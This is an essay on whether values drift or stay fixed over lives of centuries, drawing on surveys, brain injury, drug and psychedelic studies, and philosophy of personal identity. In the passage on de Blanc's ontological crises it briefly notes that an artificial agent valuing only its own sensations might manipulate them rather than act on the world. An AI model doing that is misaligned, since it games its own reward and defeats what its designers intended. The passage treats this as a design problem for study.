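Major life events seem to have little effect on people's political opinions, which counts against the idea that a settled life keeps opinions steady. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) used four surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain to follow people through marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. He compared their answers to 40 political questions with those of similar people who hadn't been through the same event. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical effect of an event was 0.01. Opinions typically moved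 by 0.14 over the years, and these events explained very little of that change.

Starting work was a partial exception. It moved some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10 and reduced trust in other people, mostly among those with little interest in politics. Most people start work when they are young, so even these changes could reflect their age as much as their new surroundings.

Keskintürk's results weaken the case that a settled life is the main reason values settle with age, at least for political opinions, but they don't rule it out. A man who divorces usually keeps his language, country, job and most of his friends. Someone who lived for 500 years could lose all of these several times, and no survey covers that much change.

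Studies of persuasion offer better evidence for the influence of social roles. In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) try to explain why Americans resist persuasion most in middle age and become easier to persuade again later. They suggest that middle-aged people hold more powerful positions, and that others expect powerful people to stick to their opinions. Among 912 workers in a national survey, power over other employees peaked in midlife. In an experiment they describe, people randomly assigned to play managers became keener on having definite opinions than those who played subordinates. Eaton and colleagues found that powerful roles explained part, but not all, of the link between age and resistance to persuasion.

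A brain that grows less flexible with age would not make people easier to persuade at seventy than at fifty. But older people may be easier to persuade for other reasons, such as a poorer memory for counterarguments. People who are open to persuasion on a policy are also not necessarily open to a new terminal value.

Research on twins and other relatives traces most of the lifelong rise in the stability of personality to people's environments rather than their genes. This could be because people's lives become more settled, or because early experience shapes the brain, which then becomes harder to change. Only in the first case would the stability depend on the environment staying the same.

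The evidence fits an account in which an early period of openness to change ends in the twenties, and experience, roles and habits then do much to stabilize people's values over the following decades. If that is right, keeping a brain at a biological age of thirty would not by itself make values as changeable as they were in youth, though keeping it at eighteen might.

The woman's long life could still unsettle her. If nobody else had her treatment, she would outlive every husband, employer and friend, and would have to find a place among strangers every few decades. She would be steadier if everyone around her lived for centuries too. Tom, by contrast, keeps the plasticity of a man of sixty, but he loses his body, his home and perhaps his marriage in a single afternoon when he is uploaded.

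Experiments on Tom's copies could eventually settle the question. Technicians could raise the plasticity of some copies without changing their surroundings, and move others into a strange society without changing their plasticity. No experiment on living people can separate the two causes as cleanly.

### Reopening sensitive periods

Doctors might do more than preserve a young brain. Some brain circuits have a sensitive period, a stage of life when experience shapes them unusually easily. Researchers have tried to use drugs to reopen these periods in adults.

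One attempt involved absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. People rarely acquire it unless they start musical training in early childhood. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, Gervain and colleagues (2013) gave a small group of men either a placebo or valproate, a drug for epilepsy and mood disorders that blocks an enzyme thought to help close sensitive periods. The men practised matching notes to people's names. Those on valproate got about 5 of 18 answers right, compared with 3.5 for those on the placebo and 3 expected from guessing. When the two groups swapped treatments and learned new names, the advantage disappeared, perhaps because the men confused the new names with the old ones.

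An average of five right answers is far from absolute pitch, and the study was too small to be strong evidence. It also tested a skill, and learning to recognise F sharp does not give a person new values.

Nardou and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, studied something closer to motivation, but in mice. They kept mice with companions on one kind of bedding and alone on another. Young mice later preferred the bedding they had shared, but adults normally didn't. After a dose of a psychedelic drug, adults learned the preference again. The effect lasted about two days with ketamine, two weeks with psilocybin or MDMA, three weeks with LSD and at least four weeks with ibogaine.

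These mice probably already liked company and learned which bedding went with it, so the bedding mattered to them only as a sign of company, not as a new value. The experiment does not show that the drugs could make a solitary animal care about company, let alone make a person care about justice.

Results in animals may not carry over to people. The antidepressant fluoxetine restored youthful plasticity to the visual system of adult rats. In *Fluoxetine does not enhance the effect of perceptual learning on visual function in adults with amblyopia*, Huttunen and colleagues (2018) gave adults with amblyopia, or lazy eye, visual training along with either fluoxetine or a placebo. Both groups saw better after training, but the fluoxetine group improved no more than the placebo group.

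Each of these studies concerns a particular circuit. Nobody has identified a circuit for values that opens in adolescence and closes in the twenties, and the impressionable years may not be a biological sensitive period. If there is one, reopening it would only make the woman's values easier to change. The direction of the change would depend on her experiences and the people around her during the few weeks it was open, just as the mice learned to like whichever bedding they had company on.

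### The worry that long-lived minds grow rigid

Some people fear that very old minds would change too little. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible as they gain experience, even though their hardware doesn't wear out. He compares them to large computer programs, which become harder to change after years of modifications because each new part has to fit all the earlier ones. Experienced emulations would eventually struggle to learn new kinds of work, so employers would replace them with copies of younger minds.

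If Hanson is right, fixing every ageing cell would not keep the woman's mind young. She would have a thirty-year-old's neurons, but five centuries of learning would have made their arrangement very hard to change. Tom could escape this rigidity by returning to an earlier saved state, but he would lose everything he had learned since.

Hanson is mainly concerned with the ability to learn and do new jobs, but someone who can't master a new trade may still fall in love, lose their faith or come to pity their enemies. The surveys also give little sign that people's values keep becoming more stable throughout life. In the Dutch study, retest correlations were lower in the oldest generation than among baby boomers. However, illness and retirement may explain this difference, and neither would affect a healthy 300-year-old.

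Power could instead make a long-lived person rigid, even if her brain stayed perfectly plastic. If people in charge hold firmly to their opinions because others expect it of them, they may loosen up only when they retire. A head of a company or a church who stayed in office for two centuries might have little reason to listen to other views in all that time.

A society of such people might be slow to correct its mistakes. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think that most cultural change of this sort happens because older people die and younger people with different opinions replace them. If nobody died, people would have to change their minds instead, and Kiley and Vaisey found very little of that in their data.

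Even very slow changes in opinion add up over 500 years. If 1% of the people who hold some opinion gave it up for good every two years, 86% of the original group would still hold it after thirty years, and their views would seem fixed. After 500 years, only 8% would still hold it, assuming everyone was equally likely to change. If some people never changed, the percentage would level off at their share of the group.

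## Whether values can be changed or protected separately from the rest of a mind

If small changes in opinion add up over 500 years, Tom has a good reason to keep his values fixed while the rest of his mind learns. He can do that only if his values occupy a part of his mind that he can close off. Suppose his brain has 100 trillion connections, an edit to his memory alters one in a million of them, or 100 million, and his values depend on one connection in 10,000. The edit will miss the connections behind his values if they all lie together in a different part of his brain, but it will alter about 10,000 of them if they are scattered evenly. His values might survive 10,000 small changes, but he couldn't be sure they would.

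Much of the disagreement about self-editing depends on whether values are separate from the rest of the mind. Armstrong predicts that people will stabilise their values, which they can do only if they can find those values and guard them. Yudkowsky fears that people will change their values by accident, and that danger is most serious if nearly any large edit to a mind disturbs them. Separate values would have a drawback too, because anyone who broke into that part of Tom's mind could change what he wanted without making him less clever.

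### Values in a small file

Hanson expects values to drift by default, but he thinks engineers might be able to build AI systems with protected values. The code for these values would be small, separate from the other modules, stored in several copies and insulated from changes elsewhere. Engineers could then improve a system's memory without changing the module that holds its values, and repair a damaged copy of that module from the others. Hanson thinks these systems might have much less internal drift and culture drift, though which of them gained power could still depend on competition and luck.

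Someone would have designed these machines for the purpose, whereas an upload starts with a brain that no engineer designed. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suspects Shulman of assuming that even a large mind's values fit in a small, fixed file. On that view, working out how to act on the file might take a lot of work, but every part of an organisation could easily store the same copy. Shulman proposes saving and restoring whole minds, and doesn't mention such a file. His method would work even if nobody knew which parts of Tom made him love leisure.

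Hanson doubts that a large mind's values separate easily from the rest of it. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may diverge too. He points out that a single brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and that a small team has more unified values than a nation. This is weak evidence about Tom as he is now, since a single brain is the most unified of these examples. The argument would matter more if he grew by adding new regions with different specialities.

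One reader of Hanson's essay thought that an organisation's members would need to share only one value, that of putting the organisation's needs above their own lives. Tom could similarly try to protect a single commitment instead of his whole outlook. He would have less to protect, but that commitment would have to override everything else he came to want, and he would still need to understand what it required.

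### Values spread through a mind

Finnveden and colleagues, in their report for Forethought, describe human values as a combination of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. Ruth's concern for animals might include distress when a lamb cries, a habit of reading labels, memories of a childhood dog and a belief that pigs can be afraid. If an edit dulled the distress, she would still have the habit and the belief, and she might go on refusing lamb for years. But her concern would have less support, and she might lose it sooner if she moved to a sheep-farming valley.

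Finnveden and colleagues also list what usually changes people's values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They think people respond to these at least partly because responding helped their ancestors. If so, the brain has mechanisms that let events alter values, and Tom couldn't disable them all without giving up learning.

A value can be spread across the brain and still have a simple control, just as one thermostat can turn down all the radiators that heat a house. An editor might weaken all of Ruth's concern for animals by changing one setting, without finding any place where the concern was stored. So if damage to a small region changes what someone cares about, their values depend on that region but aren't necessarily stored there.

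### When a value's concepts disappear

Even a perfectly protected value can become impossible to fulfil when a person's beliefs change. In 1556 the woman born in 1526 wants her dead father's soul to leave purgatory, and she pays a priest to say Masses for him. By 1700 she no longer believes in purgatory. Nobody has tampered with her wish, but given her new beliefs, nothing could fulfil it. She might replace it with a wish to honour her father's memory or to relieve the suffering of people she can reach, or she might drop it.

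De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is a mind's model of what the world contains. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it isn't obvious how the agent should judge whether it has succeeded.

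He suggests translating the old values into the new model. Let U give the value of each state in the old model, and let φ (phi) match each state in the new model to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each match. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states that φ matches to it:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the old states o. To find φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that best lets each model imitate the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should end up close to where the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sights.

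De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. De Blanc's program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The agent still wants only the right-hand end, as we would hope.

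The same translation works less well for an agent that wanted only the third of the four places. Although the translation worked as intended, the agent now gives full value to the fourth of the five places and about half as much to the third. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and computers couldn't apply it to large models. Purgatory is also a harder case than the corridor, because nothing in the woman's new model closely resembles purgatory.

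An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own sensations, which it will still have whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's designers want it to affect the world, and it might manipulate its sensations instead. If the woman had wanted only to feel that her father was at peace, she could have edited herself to feel it.

Writers disagree about whether people go through severe crises of this kind. LessWrong's page *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Wei Dai, in *Ontological crisis in humans*, thinks that case is fairly mild, since a world of people and matter isn't very different without God. He is more troubled by pain and the self. Our values rely on thinking of pain as attached to a person and of one person as "me", but physics describes particles and has no such labels.

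A reader replied that learning apples are made of atoms had never stopped him from eating them. Dai thinks this is because people keep their everyday model and consult physics only when they need it. He doubts this will keep working once minds can merge or run as huge numbers of copies. Tom, for example, wants leisure for himself. If a thousand copies of him are running, he has to decide whether "himself" covers all of them, only the one doing the thinking, or those that split off in the past week. His values at sixty don't settle this, because he had never had to choose.

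Another reader thought the old values could survive if the agent kept its old way of describing the world in everyday concepts. Tom would have to protect his concepts along with his values, and perhaps also the memories and perceptions that give those concepts their meaning. Each addition would bring his small file closer to a complete copy of himself.

### Brain injury and moral judgement

Brain injuries offer a rough test of whether values can change while other abilities stay intact. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six people who had damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was generally intact, and people with this damage usually still know social and moral rules. But five of the six had severely reduced empathy,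 embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses.

The six patients, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. All three groups gave similar answers when the situation had no moral element or when the harm was indirect, as in diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed over 13 difficult cases of direct harm, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, where the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. At those odds, if 30% of healthy people approved of an action, about 67% of the patients would, though with only six patients the true figure could be quite different.

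In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of caring for it, every patient rejected the harm, so they clearly still objected to cruelty. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit rules, which forbid harming people but also favour saving as many as possible. On this account, the patients kept their principles, and their judgement changed only when two principles conflicted. Yet someone who no longer feels compassion or guilt seems to have lost part of caring about people, even if they still answer easy questions correctly.

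Other results make it harder to say that these patients simply became more calculating. They were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, even though this left them with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this money was real, while the moral dilemmas had no consequences, so we don't know what the patients would do in a real one. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they also tend to judge an act by its result and overlook what the person intended. That looks more like trouble imagining another person's mind than a change in values.

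Damage to this region can do more harm in childhood than in adulthood. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that injuries to it and its neighbours before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. People injured as adults had already learned the rules. The region may therefore matter more for acquiring some values than for storing them. If so, repairing the woman's would be less risky at thirty than at ten.

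The result that should worry Tom most concerns the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events and has strong connections to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues gave similar dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. These patients approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did, the opposite of what Koenigs and colleagues had found. If damage to a memory region can shift moral judgement, an edit that improves memory might shift it too.

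Both results could come from changes in emotional arousal, which researchers measure through tiny changes in sweating. McCormick and colleagues recorded more arousal than usual in their patients. By contrast, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* notes that people with ventromedial damage don't show the usual response before they approve of harm. Healthy people with stronger responses approve of harm less often. Arousal may be one of the simple controls that can affect many judgements at once. It can't be the only one, since the patients who felt too little about the dilemmas reacted too strongly to unfair offers.

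### Drugs and electrodes

The brain uses dopamine both to control movement and to pursue rewards. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that make it, and many take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub and colleagues, 2010) assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, and found at least one of these problems in 17.1% of those on the drugs and 6.9% of the rest. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found very similar rates, 15.4% of 253 patients on the drugs and 6.9% of 217 others.

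Neither comparison proves that the drugs were responsible, because doctors didn't choose at random who took them. Better evidence comes from following patients over time. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* describes a study in which Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients, most of whom took the drugs at some point. About 45% developed a problem within five years. The problems were more common with larger doses and longer treatment, and gradually went away when patients stopped the drugs.

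In some patients, the drug may have strengthened an old temptation instead of creating a new one. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients in Spain and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The affected patients were more likely than others to have had such problems before, or to have an impulsive personality.

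Doctors define these disorders as an inability to resist temptation (Toś, Grażyńska and colleagues, 2023, *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease*). That definition suggests a change in impulse rather than in values, but a patient's behaviour alone can't confirm it. A man who gambles every night but begs his wife to hide his bank cards still wants what he used to want, whereas a man who secretly opens new accounts because he now thinks gambling is the best thing in his life may not. A survey that records only whether each man gambles compulsively will count them as the same. Recovery after stopping the drug doesn't distinguish them either, since the drug could have changed the second man's values only while he took it.

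The drugs have these effects because a swallowed pill can't act on movement pathways without also acting on reward pathways. An upload's programmers might be able to imitate the drug only in the circuits that control Tom's hands, leaving his reward circuits alone. Editing an emulation without side effects is therefore probably easier than the evidence from drugs suggests, at least where two functions share a chemical but not a circuit.

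Deep brain stimulation already targets a smaller area, using surgically implanted electrodes that deliver current to a chosen spot. It usually treats Parkinson's disease and sometimes severe psychiatric illness. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione and colleagues, 2014) describes a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never been a great music lover. He became devoted to Johnny Cash's songs and stopped playing his old favourites, but he returned to those favourites whenever his stimulator ran down. He seems to have gained something he enjoyed for its own sake, and the change was very specific. But this was one man's taste in music, so we can't infer that a current could make somebody care about justice.

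Researchers dispute how often deep brain stimulation changes a patient's personality or identity. *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) searched more than 1,500 articles and found that claims about such changes rested on very little direct evidence. Ethicists had mostly relied on a few small studies and striking cases. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh and colleagues, 2018) replied that the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not show whether the current itself caused a change. A patient who recovers from decades of illness may leave a job or a marriage because recovery has made it possible. Worsening disease, or the cuts in medication that often follow surgery, could also change a patient. Until someone separates these causes and asks patients what they care about as well as how they behave, we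 can't learn much about values from this evidence.

### Psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs change the brain for a few hours, but people often say the experience changed their outlook permanently. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony and compared the answers of 122 of them over time. On average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical, by about a third of a standard deviation after four weeks and nearly half of one after six months. The ceremonies had no control group, so the researchers also gave similar questions to patients in a depression trial. The 30 who received psilocybin moved in the same direction, while the 29 who took an ordinary antidepressant didn't.

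Other people's influence may explain some of this. Participants who felt emotionally in step with their group tended to change more, and the strength of this link depended on how prone they were to conform. The finding has also been hard to reproduce. Researchers who later followed people taking psilocybin outside a laboratory found little or no change in most such beliefs, although the participants did attribute more mind to plants and rocks.

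A change in Ruth's beliefs about what has a mind could change what her concern covers, as a change in her concept of suffering could, even though such beliefs aren't values. If she came to believe that plants could suffer, her concern would extend to them.

*Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (2026) reports the most direct test of values, a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers received 25 mg of psilocybin, 10 mg or an inactive placebo. Eight and 85 days later, both psilocybin groups reported more appreciation for life, concern for others and sense of purpose than the placebo group. However, the volunteers were describing their own changes, and most could probably tell whether they had taken a psychedelic, so some may have reported becoming kinder because they expected to. We would learn more if researchers also observed how the volunteers treated other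 people.

Even if the reports are accurate, they may not describe new terminal values. *Psychedelic unselfing* describes a businessman who told the inventor of LSD that the drug had given him a sense for art and a deep concern with religion. That would be a radical change, but the article says people more often report moderate changes or a stronger connection to values they already had. For example, if a father who has always cared about his children starts coming home for dinner, he has changed how he acts on an old value.

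There is little sign that psychedelics change political attitudes in a consistent way. Carhart-Harris and Lyons gave psilocybin to seven patients with depression and found that their views became less authoritarian. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (2026) reports three further studies with no significant change. A two-month survey of 21,990 adults suggests that the setting may matter. In *Tripping during a political convention was linked to more support for political violence*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who took psychedelics around the Fourth of July later supported partisan violence less, while those who took them around the party conventions supported it more. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the drug may not have caused either change. If it did, it made attitudes easier to change without determining the direction, much as reopening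 a sensitive period might.

### Editing one thing at a time

The injuries and drugs in these cases affected broad capacities, such as guilt, arousal and the pursuit of rewards, and each capacity supports many values. None of the cases shows that a person's values are all located in one place, and nobody in these studies lost their concern for animals while keeping every other concern. If most values depend on broad capacities like these, Tom may find it easier to make himself generally more compassionate than to make himself care about a particular forest.

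The cases also suggest that changing one part of a mind can leave much of the rest intact. Patients with ventromedial damage kept most of their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules, and the man with the electrodes changed his favourite singer without otherwise becoming a different person. Tom could plausibly edit his sense of smell, or the circuits that move his fingers, with little risk to his values. He should be more careful with memory, and most careful with emotion and reward. Even small risks would add up over hundreds of edits.

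Tom would also need demanding tests. If his friends had tested the six patients on only the eight easy cases, they would have found nothing wrong, because every patient gave the normal answers. They would have learned more from the difficult dilemmas, and more still from the patients' families. After a memory edit, Tom's friends should put the edited copy in situations where two of his values conflict and something real is at stake. They should also watch how he treats people when he doesn't think it matters.

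An editor who understood the emulation well enough might eventually do better than any surgeon. The editor could change Tom's memory, then adjust his emotional responses until they matched the original's. That would protect the feelings and habits that make up his values, but not the concepts he uses to apply them. If Tom used his improved memory for three centuries of philosophy, he might conclude that "leisure" had never had a very clear meaning. He could ask a saved copy of himself what he used to mean by it, but the copy would probably describe a Sunday afternoon in the body he had before he was uploaded.

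## Whether a mind with different values is still the same person

If Tom has to ask a saved copy what he used to mean by "leisure", he may wonder whether he is the same person who meant it. The answer affects who may decide what he should want, because promises and contracts usually bind only the people who make them. If Tom at 500 is a different person from Tom at 60, he could fairly complain that a stranger locked in his values.

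Friends who say that Ruth "isn't the same person" since she moved usually mean only that she has changed. They would still expect her to repay money she borrowed before the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* distinguishes similarity from numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Identical twins can be alike in nearly every way and still be two people. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can change and still be the same person in the numerical sense.

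### Connectedness and continuity

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two psychological relations between a person at different times. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between the times at which a person shows a lasting character trait. It comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of these links in which each step is strong enough, and it is all-or-nothing.

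An example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid shows the difference. A boy steals fruit from an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the theft. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the theft. No memory links the general directly to the boy, but a chain of memories connects them through the officer.

Parfit counted a step as strong enough if it preserved at least half the direct connections that hold over a day in almost any actual life. Nobody has explained why the fraction should be half, but for slow change it hardly matters. Suppose half of Tom's connections to any given day fade every fifty years. He keeps more than 99.99% of them from one day to the next, far above Parfit's threshold. Yet only 15% of his connections to that day remain after 137 years, and about 0.1% after 500. Continuity usually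 comes with a fair amount of connectedness over an ordinary lifetime, but over five centuries Tom could have perfect continuity and almost no connectedness.

Other philosophers think a person is a human organism, who survives for as long as the same biological life continues. They would say the woman with the young brain is still herself at 500, whatever she has come to want, as long as her doctors replace her tissue gradually. An upload isn't an organism, so if the scan destroyed Tom's brain and body, they would say he died that day. But they often accept that psychological relations matter more when we ask whom to care about, so they too can ask how much the woman at 30 should care about the woman at 500.

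### Methuselah

On the ordinary view, people who hope to survive want a future person to be them. The American philosopher David Lewis wanted to reconcile this view with the claim that they want psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called the R-relation. His *Survival and Identity* treats a person as a collection of brief stages, such as Tom on Tuesday afternoon. The stages must all be R-related to one another, and the collection must not be part of a larger one of the same kind. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* illustrates the last condition with Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln's stages from 1850 to 1859 are all R-related, but they don't make up a person by themselves because they belong to a larger such collection.

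In an ordinary life, this definition picks out one person. Lewis tested it on Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. He supposed that Methuselah's memories, ambitions and character gradually fade, and arbitrarily chose 137 years as the longest gap between two R-related stages. Methuselah at 100 is then R-related to Methuselah at 200, who is R-related to Methuselah at 300, but the stages at 100 and 300 aren't R-related, so no person can include both. Every unbroken stretch of 137 years is a person.

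The earliest of these people lasts from Methuselah's birth until he is 137, and the latest from when he is 832 until his death. Others can begin at any moment in between, so there are infinitely many. Counting only those who begin at his birth or on a birthday, there are 833. On his 400th birthday, his body holds 138 of these 833, including one who began when he was 263 and is about to end and one who is just beginning.

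Lewis lets the people in Methuselah's life overlap. If seven people lived it one after another, one would end and the next would begin at midnight on some birthday, although the man before midnight and the man after it would share nearly all their memories and values. Lewis also offers a way of counting stages instead of people, which gives the more normal answer of one on Methuselah's 400th birthday, because everyone in his body that day shares the same stage.

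Campbell (2001), in *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, finds Lewis's account highly implausible. Unlike Lewis's account, the standard psychological theory allows a future person to be you, and to have everything that matters in your survival, without any direct connection to you. Campbell argues that counting by stages can't rescue Lewis's view, and that the view leads to other absurdities. It also gives strange answers about long periods. Suppose Methuselah buys a house at 200 and still lives there at 400. By Lewis's definition, nobody has owned it for more than 137 years, even though nobody has sold it.

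Relying on continuity alone has odd results too. Suppose programmers replaced a thousandth of Tom's memories and character traits with Ruth's every year. After 1,000 years, the emulation would remember Ruth's childhood and care about Ruth's animals. Each year's change would be tiny, so continuity with Tom would never break, but few people would say that Tom had survived.

The number of people in a long life may also depend on facts nobody knows yet. Lewis imagined that all of Methuselah's connections eventually fade, but the surveys of values described earlier are too short to show whether part of a person's outlook lasts indefinitely. If part of the woman's outlook did, and it was enough to keep her stages R-related for 500 years, then even Lewis would count her as one person.

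### Whether a longer life would weaken concern for the future

In 2002, some bioethicists expected genetic treatments to extend the human lifespan. One of them, Walter Glannon (2002), argued against this use in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*. He claimed that a much longer life would severely weaken the links between a person's past and future mental states. That would undermine the psychological basis of identity, and with it our reasons for special concern about our own future. Glannon also worried that longer lives would make life worse for everyone collectively. John Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, takes Glannon's central claim to be that a longer biological life wouldn't bring an equally long psychological life.

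Parfit also argued that it can't be irrational to care less about your distant future if you are only weakly connected to it, with few of your present hopes, loves and ideals surviving until then. But he denied that this made a comfortable old age any less in your self-interest, because every part of a life counts equally toward it. He questioned instead whether self-interest is as important as people think.

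Glannon's argument gives the woman no point at which to stop her treatment. At the illustrative rate, she would keep 87% of her connections over any ten years, whether they began at thirty or at 300, so she would always have as much reason as anyone to want another decade. The argument implies only that at thirty she has little selfish reason to care whether she will be alive at 500, which doesn't make a long life bad.

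Gradual change might not remove her concern even for that distant time. Suppose her doctors discover that she will have a week of agony at 500, which a mildly painful injection at 30 would prevent. If her concern shrank in proportion to her connections, she should give that week less than 0.2% of the weight she would give to a week of agony starting tomorrow. Many people would dread it far more than that. Their dread might be a habit formed in short lives, so it doesn't prove that the concern is justified, but Glannon would have to persuade them to give it up.

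The argument also seems to apply to the lives we already have. 1000-Word Philosophy (2020) points out that toddlers have good reason to want to grow up, although as adults they will pursue things that no toddler would consider. Glannon could answer that a toddler has far fewer plans to lose than an adult. But at the illustrative rate, a person loses more than half of their connections between the ages of twenty and eighty. If weak links made a long future undesirable, they would already make old age somewhat undesirable.

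People also weaken their connections to their future selves on purpose. A timid student may spend years learning to speak up, and it would be strange if success gave her less reason to care about her future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such self-development as a reason to think continuity matters. It also describes a compromise in which continuity justifies some special concern and connectedness justifies more. On that view, the woman at thirty should care somewhat less about herself at 500 than at forty, but much more than about a stranger. Parfit thought both relations mattered but didn't say how much weight each should have.

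### Boredom or a new character

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a very long life would go wrong whether or not the person changed. His essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, tests an elixir of life on her. She goes three centuries without aging and ends up cold and indifferent to everything, even to whether she sings or stays silent. She refuses another dose and dies.

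Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that you will go on living. Someone in hospital may want painkillers for as long as they are alive and still wish their life would end. A categorical desire gives you a reason to go on living. A wish to finish a book or see a child grow up might be one. Many, but not all, terminal values would support categorical desires.

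Williams argues that if Elina's character stays constant, everything that could interest a woman like her will eventually have happened, and she will run out of categorical desires. If her character changes, she may find new interests, but it may be unclear whether the later woman is still Elina. Even if she is, her later life may have little to do with what Elina cares about now. People who fix their values, as Armstrong expects, would therefore risk boredom, while people whose values drift, as Hanson expects, would risk becoming someone else.

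John Martin Fischer has argued for decades against the claim that an endless life would become boring. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) point out that many pleasures are repeatable, such as good meals, music, sex and the company of friends, and that someone who spread them out could enjoy them indefinitely. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. The many projects that concern other people needn't run out either. A doctor, for example, would always have work because new diseases keep appearing. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that their opponents imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, although people keep writing new ones.

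This reply could apply to both Tom and Ruth without any change in what they value. The leisure Tom loves consists largely of repeatable pleasures, and Ruth will have a reason to get up for as long as animals suffer anywhere. But Lamont's sixty-two years are weak evidence of what 500 would be like. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin agree that some people might become bored, and reject only the claim that everybody must.

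An upload could also avoid boredom by forgetting. If Tom lost his memories of a thousand walks in the hills, the next one might feel new. He would still love walking, but he would have given up some of the memories that connect him to his earlier self. A long-lived mind may therefore find it hard to preserve every kind of connection to its earlier self at once.

Williams's other claim, that someone with a new character may not be you, has less support. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that staying the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires, and the example of toddlers supports their doubt. On the podcast Mortality Matters, Matthew Jernberg discusses a related requirement, that an immortal life must be recognisably human. He argues that this is too conservative about change because it amounts to demanding that our future resemble our past.

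Even if they are right about identity, people may also want their future to fit what they care about now. Suppose Ruth at thirty learns that she will drift into running a slaughterhouse and enjoy it for 400 years. She might be certain that she would still be the same person, and yet see nothing in that life to look forward to. She could object to what she would become without believing that she would cease to exist.

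### What an earlier self may demand

Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. So he signs a legal document giving the land away. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to stay loyal to the ideals he has now. Years later he does lose his ideals, and his wife has to decide whether her promise still binds her.

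The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three possible answers. If only continuity matters, she must keep her promise, because an unbroken chain links the young man to the old one. If only connectedness matters, the promise may no longer bind her. If both matter, she still has a duty to keep it, but a weaker one. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues more generally that a person's past commitments are less binding on their later self when the two selves are weakly connected.

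However, weak connections might instead strengthen the wife's obligation. She made her promise to the young man. If her husband is now practically someone else, the young man no longer exists to release her from it, and her husband has no more right to do so than a neighbour would. If Tom's friends had promised the sixty-year-old Tom that they would stop him from changing, they could avoid this problem by waking a copy saved at that age and asking it to release them.

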